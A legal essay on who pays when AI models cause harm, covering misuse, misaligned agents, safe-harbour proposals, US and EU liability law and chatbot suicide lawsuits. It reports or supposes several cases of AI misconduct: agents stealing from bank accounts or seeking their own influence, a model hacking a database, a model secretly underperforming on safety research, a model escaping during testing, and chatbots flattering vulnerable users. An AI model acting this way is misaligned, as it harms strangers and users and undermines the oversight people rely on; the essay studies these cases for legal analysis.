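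Calling the police is a bigger step than refusing a request. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI introduced a feature that lets adults name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. This is some evidence that OpenAI can identify dangerous conversations and alert an outsider, but users agree to the feature beforehand. Reporting people to the police without their consent raises harder questions about privacy and false alarms, and a jury might reasonably find that a careful company would notify a contact the user chose but not the police.

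### Software, speech and terms of use

Developers have several defences that do not depend on how careful they were. One is that software is a service, not a product. The *Garcia* court avoided a general answer by treating the chatbot app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The account holders should do fairly well under this approach, because their claims concern what an agent did. If they lose on this question, they can still sue for negligence. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims against the companies continue, and in March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in how they had designed and run those platforms.

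Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. A developer might argue that a model's output comes from the user's prompt and from text other people wrote on the internet. Plaintiffs answer that the model composed the output, so it is not somebody else's post. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes tort liability for misuse, accepts in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that Section 230 covers content from third-party users and not software in general. Plaintiffs suing social media companies, which do host other people's posts, have tried to avoid the statute by basing their claims on design features such as endless scrolling.

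The First Amendment limits the power of courts to award damages for speech, and Rinkerman counts freedom of expression among the main unsettled issues in chatbot cases. This defence is strongest when a model has only given out information that anyone could find in a library, but it can fail even then. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. However, the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, which no AI developer is likely to do. Plaintiffs may do better to base their claims on missing safeguards than on the model's words. The account holders can answer most simply that an agent transferring money out of their accounts is not expressing an idea.

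Finally, developers' terms of use forbid crime. A contract can sometimes limit the duty of care between the people who sign it, but the account holders never agreed to these terms. The terms may help the account holders' case against the developer, because a clause that forbids hacking suggests that the developer expected some users to try it. The developer could sue the thief for breach of contract, but would recover little if he has no money.

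### Ball's case against liability for misuse

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to making AI developers pay for harm their customers cause. He does not want to abolish tort liability for AI, and he agrees that OpenAI should face a lawsuit if one of its models escapes during testing and starts defrauding people.

Ball compares general-purpose models to the telephone network and the electricity supply. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may be liable if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer misuses the power. He argues that people can do so many things with these technologies that statutes and regulation deal with their misuse better than lawsuits do.

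He also doubts that foreseeability can limit a developer's liability, because if a model can help with any task, almost any crime is foreseeable. He imagines a world where people are still apes and someone starts selling spring water that gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. He asks whether the seller should be liable for everything that anyone ever does with that intelligence.

Ball also has practical objections. Judges and juries with no expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases arose. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company rather than the most blameworthy one. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, where Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue whatever its share of the blame. Only about half of the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated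 85% in the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines.

The telephone comparison seems weak, because a phone company doesn't listen to the conversations it carries, while an AI model has to process a request to carry it out, and its developer can train it to refuse. The worry about foreseeability is more serious. Ramakrishnan shares it, since he thinks a general-purpose model has too many possible misuses to foresee or insure against fully, but he treats this as an argument against strict liability and not against negligence. Under negligence law, a judge can dismiss the claim about the programming tutor and let the claim about the account-emptying agent go ahead, whereas immunity for all misuse would end both.

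Ball proposes a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these organisations, which would audit them once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over a customer's misuse.

The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private organisation could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. If the commission revoked an organisation's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection, which is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient organisation. People could still sue over a developer's own use of its models, or under statutes such as consumer protection laws. Ball also considers weaker versions, in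 which the safe harbour would cover only incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage, or courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

### What the safe harbour would remove

This proposal removes liability where it would be most useful, in crimes against strangers where a large developer could afford to pay the damages. Under Ball's full safe harbour, a certified developer that carelessly let a filter lapse would owe the account holders nothing unless the lapse amounted to gross negligence. The auditors might not notice the lapse until their next visit.

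Shielding certified developers from liability for misuse could also weaken protection against bigger disasters. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability deters such disasters only through the smaller and more likely harms that go with them. A certified developer would no longer pay for the smaller harms that misuse causes. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge legislatures to be cautious about letting regulatory compliance shield a company from lawsuits. Compliance is now usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, so companies have a reason to do more than the minimum.

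Ball objects to a system in which agents commit 10,000 frauds a day, the police have to chase every one, and the developer has no obligation to prevent them. He expects the private standards to give developers the missing incentive to prevent such misuse. The standards might work better than the courts, since an auditor can examine precautions before anyone gets hurt, including some that a jury would struggle to assess. That would depend on how strict the private organisations were, and they would be competing for developers' business.

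The account holders would be worse off in any case. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) distinguishes immunity in exchange for audits from no-fault compensation, which pays victims regardless of who was to blame. Ball praises the vaccine scheme, which is no-fault, but he does not propose a compensation fund for victims of AI misuse. Adding one would answer the objection about account holders, but not the one about incentives.

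Courts would also have to decide what counts as misuse, and a lot of money would depend on their decision. If a user tells an agent to make money by any means and it robs a bank, the developer will say the user misused the agent, and the victims will say the agent malfunctioned.

### Safeguards that the law rewards and ignores

Without a safe harbour, a developer has the most to gain in court from safeguards that a plaintiff could easily find at a competitor, such as refusal training, monitoring for known kinds of crime and closing the accounts of obvious offenders. It also has reason to protect its model weights from theft. Product liability would not cover crimes committed with a stolen model, because nobody sold it, but Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would, citing the Florida anthrax case.

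The law does much less to encourage safeguards whose benefits appear elsewhere. A developer that bans a thief gains little legally by telling its rivals about him, because if he robs people using another company's model, his victims will have trouble holding the first company liable. Ball adds that sharing safety information directly with competitors could break antitrust law. A developer also gains little legally by warning the police if courts accept OpenAI's argument that it has no duty to do so. Researchers have not yet developed safeguards that nobody can remove from an open-weight model, so a plaintiff cannot point to a working version, and a developer that neglects this research looks no worse than its rivals.

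Ramakrishnan warns that liability may even discourage developers from looking for new dangers. If a developer tests whether its agent can steal from bank accounts, finds that it can and releases it anyway, the test report will be the account holders' best evidence if they sue. A developer that never ran the test can say it did not know, and the account holders will have to persuade a jury that it should have found out.

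## Legal doctrine on harm from a model's own goals

An AI agent may steal without anyone intending it to. For example, a user might ask an agent to make some money, and it empties strangers' bank accounts. The account holders can usually recover whatever stolen money the user still has, because he has no right to keep it. If they sue the developer for the rest, they must prove the same elements of negligence as they would if someone had deliberately used the agent to steal. Some elements are easier to prove when there is no criminal, but breach is harder, because there may have been no reliable safeguard that the developer could have used.

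### Duty and purely financial loss

The developer has only a weak argument that it owed strangers no duty. OpenAI's argument in the shooting suits, that it need not warn strangers about another person's plans, doesn't work when the danger comes from the company's own agent.

The account holders still face the courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss, and American product liability has a similar limit. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty concerning AI agents that do what would be crimes if a person did them. If courts adopted that duty, it would directly cover this theft.

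Users can lose money too. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A customer in his position has a contract with the agent's supplier, but the contract may not help him. JPMorgan's customers, for example, bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

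### What a careful developer would have done

Breach is fairly easy to show if the developer skipped a precaution that its competitors take. Yao notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may need the user's approval before it edits files, runs commands or contacts other computers. OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, with limited network access. These controls address technical risks, and Yao wants similar ones for acts with legal consequences, such as large payments. A developer whose agent could move money without any check would look careless by comparison. A user who knowingly switched the checks off might share the blame, though Yao argues that this should not excuse the developer for everything the agent then does.

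The account holders have a much harder case if the agent had such controls and got around them. They would then have to name something else the developer should have done. Calling for more alignment research is too vague, since they would need to show what the research would have found. Courts rarely treat taking up an activity as negligent in itself, so the account holders would struggle to argue that the developer should never have built the agent. They might do better to argue that a careful company would have waited a few months, or released the agent without access to payment systems.

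A design-defect claim has the same weakness in states that require a reasonable alternative design. An agent that cannot open a bank's website is safer but less useful, so a jury might not consider it a reasonable alternative. Yao suggests a more specific alternative, an agent that regularly checks whether its actions still match the user's wishes. On this view, an agent without such a check is defective.

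That would give plaintiffs a specific safeguard to point to, but they would still have to show that it would have prevented the harm. Yao concedes that such checks are costly and imperfect. A check that relies on the agent's description of its plans would do little against an agent that conceals them, whereas a spending cap enforced by separate software would not depend on the agent's honesty. Plaintiffs have an easier case in states that judge a product by what an ordinary consumer would expect, because consumers do not expect an agent to rob banks.

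### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

When there is no criminal to blame, the developer will argue that it could not have foreseen what its own agent would do. Yao takes this argument seriously because neither the developer nor the user can predict the exact steps an agent will choose. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, thought it increasingly unlikely that an agent with a harmless objective would carry out a plan that overtly hurt anyone, since training also affects how a model fills the gaps in a request. A developer could have cited them in its defence at the time, but doing so became much harder after an OpenAI model hacked into another company's database in July 2026.

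The outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would rob these account holders, but developers have publicly predicted that agents will sometimes cause harm nobody asked for. The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues treats misalignment as one of the main risks of advanced AI. A plaintiff could also cite earlier incidents, such as a software maintainer's report in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code.

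Yao cites the legal scholar Lior for the view that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, even if no single failure is. This seems close to existing practice, since courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general type of harm, not its details. Yao accepts that Lior's view helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it gives courts no way to divide blame among several parties.

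Developers cannot easily avoid creating this evidence by keeping quiet, because a California statute, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But the same documents can help a developer contest breach. A report that describes a danger will usually also describe the company's efforts to reduce it, and if the developer admits there that nobody knows how to remove the danger, it can argue that it did all it reasonably could. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

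### When the developer cannot explain the cause

The account holders must prove that the agent took their money and that the developer's carelessness caused it to do so. Good logs would settle the first point. Yao would require the company that controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, approvals and the agent's tool use. If the records were missing, a court could infer that they would have hurt the company's case, or shift the burden of proof to the company.

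Account holders cannot tell from logs whether more care would have prevented the theft. Suppose an agent steals once in every 100,000 tasks, and careful developers test their agents on 10,000 tasks before release. A developer that skipped the test was careless, but the test had only about a 10% chance of catching a theft. The account holders therefore can't show that testing would more likely than not have saved their money, even though the agent will steal about 100 times if customers use it for ten million tasks. A test of 70,000 tasks would have had a roughly even chance of revealing the problem, but then the account holders would have to persuade the jury that a careful developer runs tests that large. A court that followed *Zuchowicz* might still let the jury infer that skipping the test caused the loss.

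A developer may also be unable to explain a flaw it finds in its model. Suppose a company sells a model for safety research and later discovers that the model does worse on such work, with no indication of this in its output. On matched coding tasks, the model completes 50% of the items when the company presents them as ordinary programming and 40% when it presents them as safety research. The company looks for the cause but does not find it.

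A customer then sues over safety work that the model failed to do. The model leaves 60 of every 100 items unfinished, but it would have left 50 unfinished even without underperforming. Only one failure in six comes from the underperformance, and the customer cannot show which. The company's tests are good evidence that the model tends to underperform, but poor evidence of what caused any single loss.

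The customer would also struggle to say what the company did wrong in training, since even the company does not know which part caused the gap. If an earlier model did not have the gap, the customer could argue that a model without it was feasible. The company could reply that customers want the newer model for things the older one cannot do. A failure-to-warn claim would be stronger for work done after the company discovered the problem, if it kept selling the model for safety research without telling customers.

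Courts let a jury infer negligence from an unexplained accident if such accidents do not normally happen without it, as when a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. An AI agent robbing a bank may also suggest negligence, but the inference fails if agents built by careful developers sometimes rob banks too.

The Restatement has a similar rule for products. A jury may infer a defect without identifying it if the product failed in a way that ordinarily points to one, as when a new kettle explodes. This rule is more promising for victims of misalignment because they would not have to prove carelessness or show that a safer design was possible. The developer would answer that occasional bad behaviour is normal for this kind of product, and courts would have to decide whether a model robbing a bank is more like a kettle exploding or a search engine returning a poor result.

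Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that agents behave partly at random and adapt to their users, so nobody can reliably separate what the human contributed from what the machine did. They would stop trying to trace causes and use strict liability or no-fault compensation, designed sector by sector. Their argument doesn't quite fit the bank-account example, where it is clear enough that the user did not ask for a theft. That example lacks a link between the agent's behaviour and something the developer should have done differently. Strict liability would still remove the need for that link.

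### Abnormally dangerous activities

A developer that argues that no amount of care could have prevented the theft may help the plaintiff argue for strict liability. Under the current Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

Misalignment fits the definition of an abnormally dangerous activity better than misuse does. A thief who misuses a model is not taking reasonable care, so the danger he adds does not count towards the test. Courts refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous for much the same reason. When an agent misbehaves on an innocent instruction, the developer and the user may both have been careful, and the rule concerns the risk that remains despite such care.

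The rest of the definition is harder for a plaintiff to meet. Stolen money is not physical harm, so the account holders would recover nothing, although people injured when an agent shut down a hospital's computers might. The plaintiff would also have to persuade a judge that the risk of physical harm is highly significant, even though most agents are used for tasks such as writing code and booking travel. Whether the activity is in common use depends on whether the court describes it as using AI models, which very many people do, or as training the most advanced ones, which only a few companies do.

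A court could limit strict liability to models above some level of capability, or to agents that run without supervision. Judges might well leave such limits to legislatures, some of which have considered bills on strict liability for AI.

### Treating the agent as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. If courts extended this rule to AI agents, the account holders would not have to prove that anyone was careless. They would also largely avoid the problem of purely financial loss, because theft of the money by a human employee would be a tort for which courts do compensate lost money.

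Riedl and Desai explain why software does not fit the legal definition of an agent. In law, an agent agrees to act for another person under that person's control, and owes that person loyalty. Human agents also have a financial reason to stay within their authority. If you authorise an assistant to spend $100 on a courier and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may owe you the other $50. A program cannot agree to anything, and it has no money to pay with. These differences matter less for an employer's liability, which partly rests on the idea that whoever profits from the work should bear its risks, but courts would still be making new law by extending it to software.

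Courts would also have to decide who the employer is. The user set the task and would have kept the money, while the developer trained the agent and decided what it could do. Making the user pay would punish someone who gave a harmless instruction and may have little money.

Yao treats the user as the person who hired the agent, and uses the logs to sort cases. If the logs show that the agent took the harmful step as a means to the user's goal, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor to achieve a result, and leaves the method to the contractor, is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The theft falls under this rule because emptying accounts is a way to make money. The user would therefore not be liable, and Yao would look to the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers.

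In the version Carro and Lagnado tested, the agent steals to increase its own influence, so it is pursuing its own goal instead of the user's. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons a delivery round to run a private errand, which courts call a frolic. An employer is not liable for harm an employee causes on a frolic, so the user is again not liable. Yao would instead hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

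These rules are only reasons not to hold the user liable. The law of frolics releases an employer without making anyone else liable in the employer's place. If a court treated the developer as the employer, the same rule would release the developer, and the further an agent strayed from its instructions, the safer its developer would be from a lawsuit. Yao avoids that result by turning to product liability, but this again raises the question of whether a safer design existed.

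### Treating the agent as an animal

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not. The law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, the law either traces responsibility to a person, for instance through product liability or the rules on animals, which also cause harm for reasons of their own, or treats the harm as an "act of god", for which nobody pays.

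The rule for domestic animals is less strict than the one for tigers. Mukherjee and Chang note that the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only if the keeper knows, or has reason to know, that the animal is abnormally dangerous.

The dog rule would suit misalignment well. The developer of an agent with no history of theft would be liable only for negligence. Once a test or an earlier incident had shown that the agent steals, the developer would have to pay for later thefts even if nobody knew how to prevent them, though it could avoid this liability by not selling the agent. Because copies of an agent share the same weights, one theft would be a warning about all of them, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs.

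This rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous tendencies, although the words "reason to know" would cover some developers that deliberately avoided finding out. A court would also have to decide who counts as the model's keeper. That is presumably the developer if the model runs on the developer's computers, but for an open-weight model it might be whoever downloaded it.

Liability rules for animals mainly cover physical harm, and a judge may find the comparison too strange to adopt. Mukherjee and Chang themselves note that AI systems can reason in ways that animals cannot. The comparison is most useful for showing that strict liability for something with a will of its own is an old idea that a legislature could adapt.

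### Models that nobody sold

American product liability would not cover harm done by a model while its developer is still running it only internally, even if the developer meant to sell the model later.

Victims could still sue for negligence, and breach may be easier to prove than it would be for a finished product. A court can determine whether the developer had connected the test computers to the internet even if it can't explain why the model tried to escape. Strict liability for dangerous activities such as demolition, or for keeping dangerous animals such as tigers, doesn't require a sale either.

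### California's bar on blaming the AI

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could fly to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterward. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages and fees.

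The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's senators, cites this case and adds that no defendant was known to have won with such an argument. California still enacted AB 316, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI system did. Senators amended it in response. The final text, which Public.Law publishes as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

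AB 316 therefore bars the developer of the thieving agent from arguing in a California court that the agent made its own decision and that nobody else is responsible. It presumably also bars the argument that the agent's decision was a superseding cause, as a human criminal's might be. The developer can still argue that no test available at the time would have revealed the problem. The account holders must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage, so AB 316 leaves the most difficult parts of their case unchanged. A jury may also find it hard to tell "the agent acted on its own" from "we could not have foreseen what the agent would do".

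The statute also covers users, which may limit Yao's approach in California. A user who argues that the agent went on a frolic comes close to arguing that it acted autonomously. A better defense would be that the user gave a reasonable instruction and took reasonable care.

AB 316 applies only to civil suits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a wider "responsibility gap" in criminal law, where a user gives a lawful instruction, the agent commits a crime, and possibly nobody is guilty because no human intended the crime. The gap is smaller in negligence law because a plaintiff need not prove that anyone intended harm.

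### The European directive on defective products

In the European Union, someone harmed by a misaligned model may have a better claim. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, so European courts won't need to repeat the American argument about whether a model is a product.

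Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim does not have to describe a safer design, so a court can find an agent defective even if nobody yet knows how to build a safer one. In the United States, having to describe a safer design may be the biggest obstacle to a claim over misalignment.

Courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning after release. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that manufacturers are responsible for defects that arise while a product is still under their control, including those caused by a failure to provide updates. A developer that runs a model on its own computers controls it for as long as it offers the service, so it could not escape liability by showing that the agent learned to steal only after the sale.

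The directive also makes a defect easier to prove when a failure is unexplained. A court may presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. If a user asks an agent to make money and it robs a bank, the use is certainly foreseeable and the robbery looks like an obvious malfunction. A court may also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the victim shows that it is likely but still finds it excessively difficult to prove, for technical reasons, after the company has disclosed its evidence. A developer that did not understand its own model would have trouble rebutting either presumption.

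Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party's act contributed to the harm. This rule matters more for misuse than for harm from a model's own goals. For example, if a hacker exploits a flaw in an agent, the developer is still liable as long as the flaw made the agent defective.

Developers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. It does not cover defects that could be discovered but not fixed. A developer that had published a paper on its agents' tendency to break rules would struggle to use it. A developer surprised by a wholly new kind of failure might succeed, at least until somebody discovered the problem, because the defence also counts knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Member states can exclude the defence. Finland is doing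 so, while Covington lists nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden.

The account holders would still recover nothing for their stolen money, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data. If the agent had wiped an account holder's family photographs, for example, the developer would have to pay compensation. Only individuals can claim, so the bank could not use the directive either. The directive also does not clearly cover a model that escapes during testing, because the developer has not yet put it on the market or into service.

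### Which countries have adopted it

Each EU member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from the law firm Reed Smith, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished as of late summer 2026. Of the other 24 member states, twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

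Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that Germany's parliament would vote on 8 October, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the bill had passed. So at least four parliaments had approved the new rules by early December, and others with drafts may have done so too. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill five days before the deadline. Until a late country acts, people there will generally have to sue under its older law.

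### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law. It would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Those rules might have helped the account holders in countries where negligence law covers financial loss. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

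Recent incidents have revived the argument, including over harm that models cause before commercial release (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, a leading Socialist called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and a Green member asked for a liability law that covers testing and development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The act lets regulators fine developers but does not give victims a claim for damages.

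## Lawsuits over violence, self-harm and abuse involving chatbots

American judges have so far encountered these doctrines mostly in suits about chatbots. Some suits concern users who killed themselves or lost touch with reality. The plaintiffs blame the chatbot for flattering or manipulating the user, behavior that is closer to misalignment than to misuse. Other suits concern people whom a user attacked, stalked or humiliated.

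As far as public reports show, no court had decided by early December 2026 whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to the victim of a chatbot user's violence. None of the suits in the table had reached a jury.

| Suit | Victim | What the plaintiffs blame | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (Florida) | A 14-year-old user | Humanlike chatbots, and an app without age checks | Settled in January 2026, after a judge let most claims proceed |
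| *Raine* and similar suits (California) | Mostly users | Flattery and emotional dependence | Still before the San Francisco court |
| Connecticut killing | The user's mother, and the user | Support for the user's delusions | Suits in state and federal court |
| Florida State University shooting | The gunman's victims | Encouragement of the gunman | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | Pupils, school staff and relatives | Failure to alert the police | OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
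| North Carolina murder plot | The user's husband | Support for delusions, then a plan for murder | Complaint filed |
| *St. Clair v. xAI* (New York) | A woman in altered photographs | Sexual images made on request | Complaint filed |

### The ruling in *Garcia*

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. According to his mother's complaint, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023 and came to believe he was in love with a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, and in February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and asked the chatbot what it would think if he came home to it right then. It replied "please do my sweet king", and moments later he shot himself.

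His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, who asked Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In her order of 21 May, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Conway let the claims for negligence, product liability, wrongful death, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment go ahead. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because their alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia herself.

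Conway rejected one of Garcia's two arguments that the company owed her son a duty. Garcia argued that the company had a special relationship with him because it controlled the app. Conway found no authority for this, since the Florida cases concern institutions such as hospitals that take physical custody of a patient. But Florida law also puts a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harming others, if they are in a position to control the risk. Conway held that releasing the app had created such a risk.

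That rule does not require the victim to be a user. The suit over the Florida State University shooting is also before a federal court in Florida, so the plaintiff can argue that the same rule protects bystanders. But Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and her case involved no criminal third party.

Conway treated the app as a product in its design, but not in the ideas expressed in it. Garcia alleged design flaws including the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, and chatbots that imitated human mannerisms, for instance by stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these flaws. A plaintiff in another case could use the same reasoning to turn a complaint about what a chatbot said into a complaint about the design that made it say such things. If courts accept that, the exception for ideas will not protect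 developers much.

Conway left the free-speech defence open. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words produced by a language model express anything. The free-speech organisation FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis "cursory" and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

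The claim against Google matters to any developer whose model another company builds into an app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and supplied the computing power to run it. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. It would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to what Google had already made public.

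She also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. The evidence of that knowledge was a warning from Google's researchers about the dangers of an earlier chatbot model. Ramakrishnan's worry that safety research can become evidence against the company that did it therefore has some basis. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider what Google had done afterwards to correct the problems. Google could have presented that evidence at a trial.

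Garcia's case did not go to trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported for CNN. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings contained no admission of liability and no details of the terms, according to Fortune (2026).

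Because the case settled, no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or how much the defendants owed in damages. The defendants preferred a settlement to a trial, but legal fees and publicity could explain that choice just as well as a fear of losing. Other developers can learn little from the settlement about what they should expect to pay, because the amount is undisclosed.

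### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Ayanian, they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, an argument that does not require them to describe a safer design.

By November 2025, other plaintiffs had filed seven similar suits in California's state courts, and their lawyers asked for one judge to handle all eight. According to Spill's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which reposts a summary by the law professor Eugene Volokh, the users who died were between 16 and 48 years old. Three of the plaintiffs are surviving users who say ChatGPT harmed them psychologically.

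In their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers blame features that OpenAI allegedly designed to make users emotionally dependent. These include memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and flattery that mirrors and affirms whatever the user feels.

Describing flattery as a design choice instead of an accident of training helps the plaintiffs argue that a safer design was possible, because OpenAI could have chosen differently. They have some evidence for this, since OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. Even if these plaintiffs win, victims of a harmful tendency that nobody knew how to remove might lose because they could not show that a safer design was possible.

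In four of the suits, the plaintiffs also rely on negligence per se, a rule under which a defendant who violates a safety statute has breached its duty of care. They cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. That ban may be hard to apply, because the plaintiffs would have to identify someone who acted deliberately. The chatbot is not a legal person, and as far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI was reading the conversations as they happened.

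In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and added four more cases, bringing the total to twelve. OpenAI supported the move, while Adam's father and First County Bank, which represents the mother killed in Connecticut, opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, which kept OpenAI from filing a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss. This delayed the first ruling on whether OpenAI owed the plaintiffs a duty.

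In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several families, announced three new suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*) that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that a boy with his character was bound to suffer. The father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" (a Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" in three sessions.

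A jury might find Mathias's case harder to judge than that of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. On the morning he died, Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it replied with a farewell saying he "did good". A filter could plausibly have caught that message. In Mathias's case, the alleged harm built up over conversations about philosophy, and his family would have to show what a careful developer should have noticed.

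The number of suits is poor evidence of how much harm ChatGPT does. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had more than 700 million weekly users. At the world's average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 60,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The families therefore have to rely on what the chatbot said in each case, and the public has mostly seen passages that the families' lawyers selected.

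### OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint by arguing that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It cited its terms of use, which forbid people under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. It also said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

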